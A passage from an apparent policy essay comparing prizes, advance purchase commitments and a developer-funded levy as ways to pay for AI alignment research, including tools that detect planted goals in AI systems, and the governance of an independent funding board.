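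Prizes and advance purchase commitments pay only for success. A government could promise to buy the first ten uses of a tool that finds planted goals at $3 million each, which would cover the method's $30 million cost in the earlier example. A similar commitment of $1.5 billion helped bring pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries, although the vaccines were already nearly ready. These schemes suit interpretability and formal guarantees, where a judge can test a tool or check a proof. They are a poor fit for theory, because nobody can say in advance what a successful theory of goals would look like, and a small nonprofit can't work for five years without pay.

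Grants can support that kind of work, and a levy on developers could pay for the grants. Britain has charged gambling companies a levy since April 2025 and spends a fifth of the money on research. A levy of 0.5% of revenue would cost an AI developer with $20 billion in sales $100 million a year, far more than it would spend on even an AAL-3 audit. Developers could freely copy the results because all of them would have paid for the research, and none could lower its levy by choosing a cheaper auditor.

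The levy seems the best of these for deep alignment research, provided that developers have no say in who gets the money. An independent board would have to choose the projects, and it could fail by favouring fashionable topics or its members' friends. Members who know the subject but have no financial tie to an AI company would also be hard to find, since those companies employ so many of the experts.
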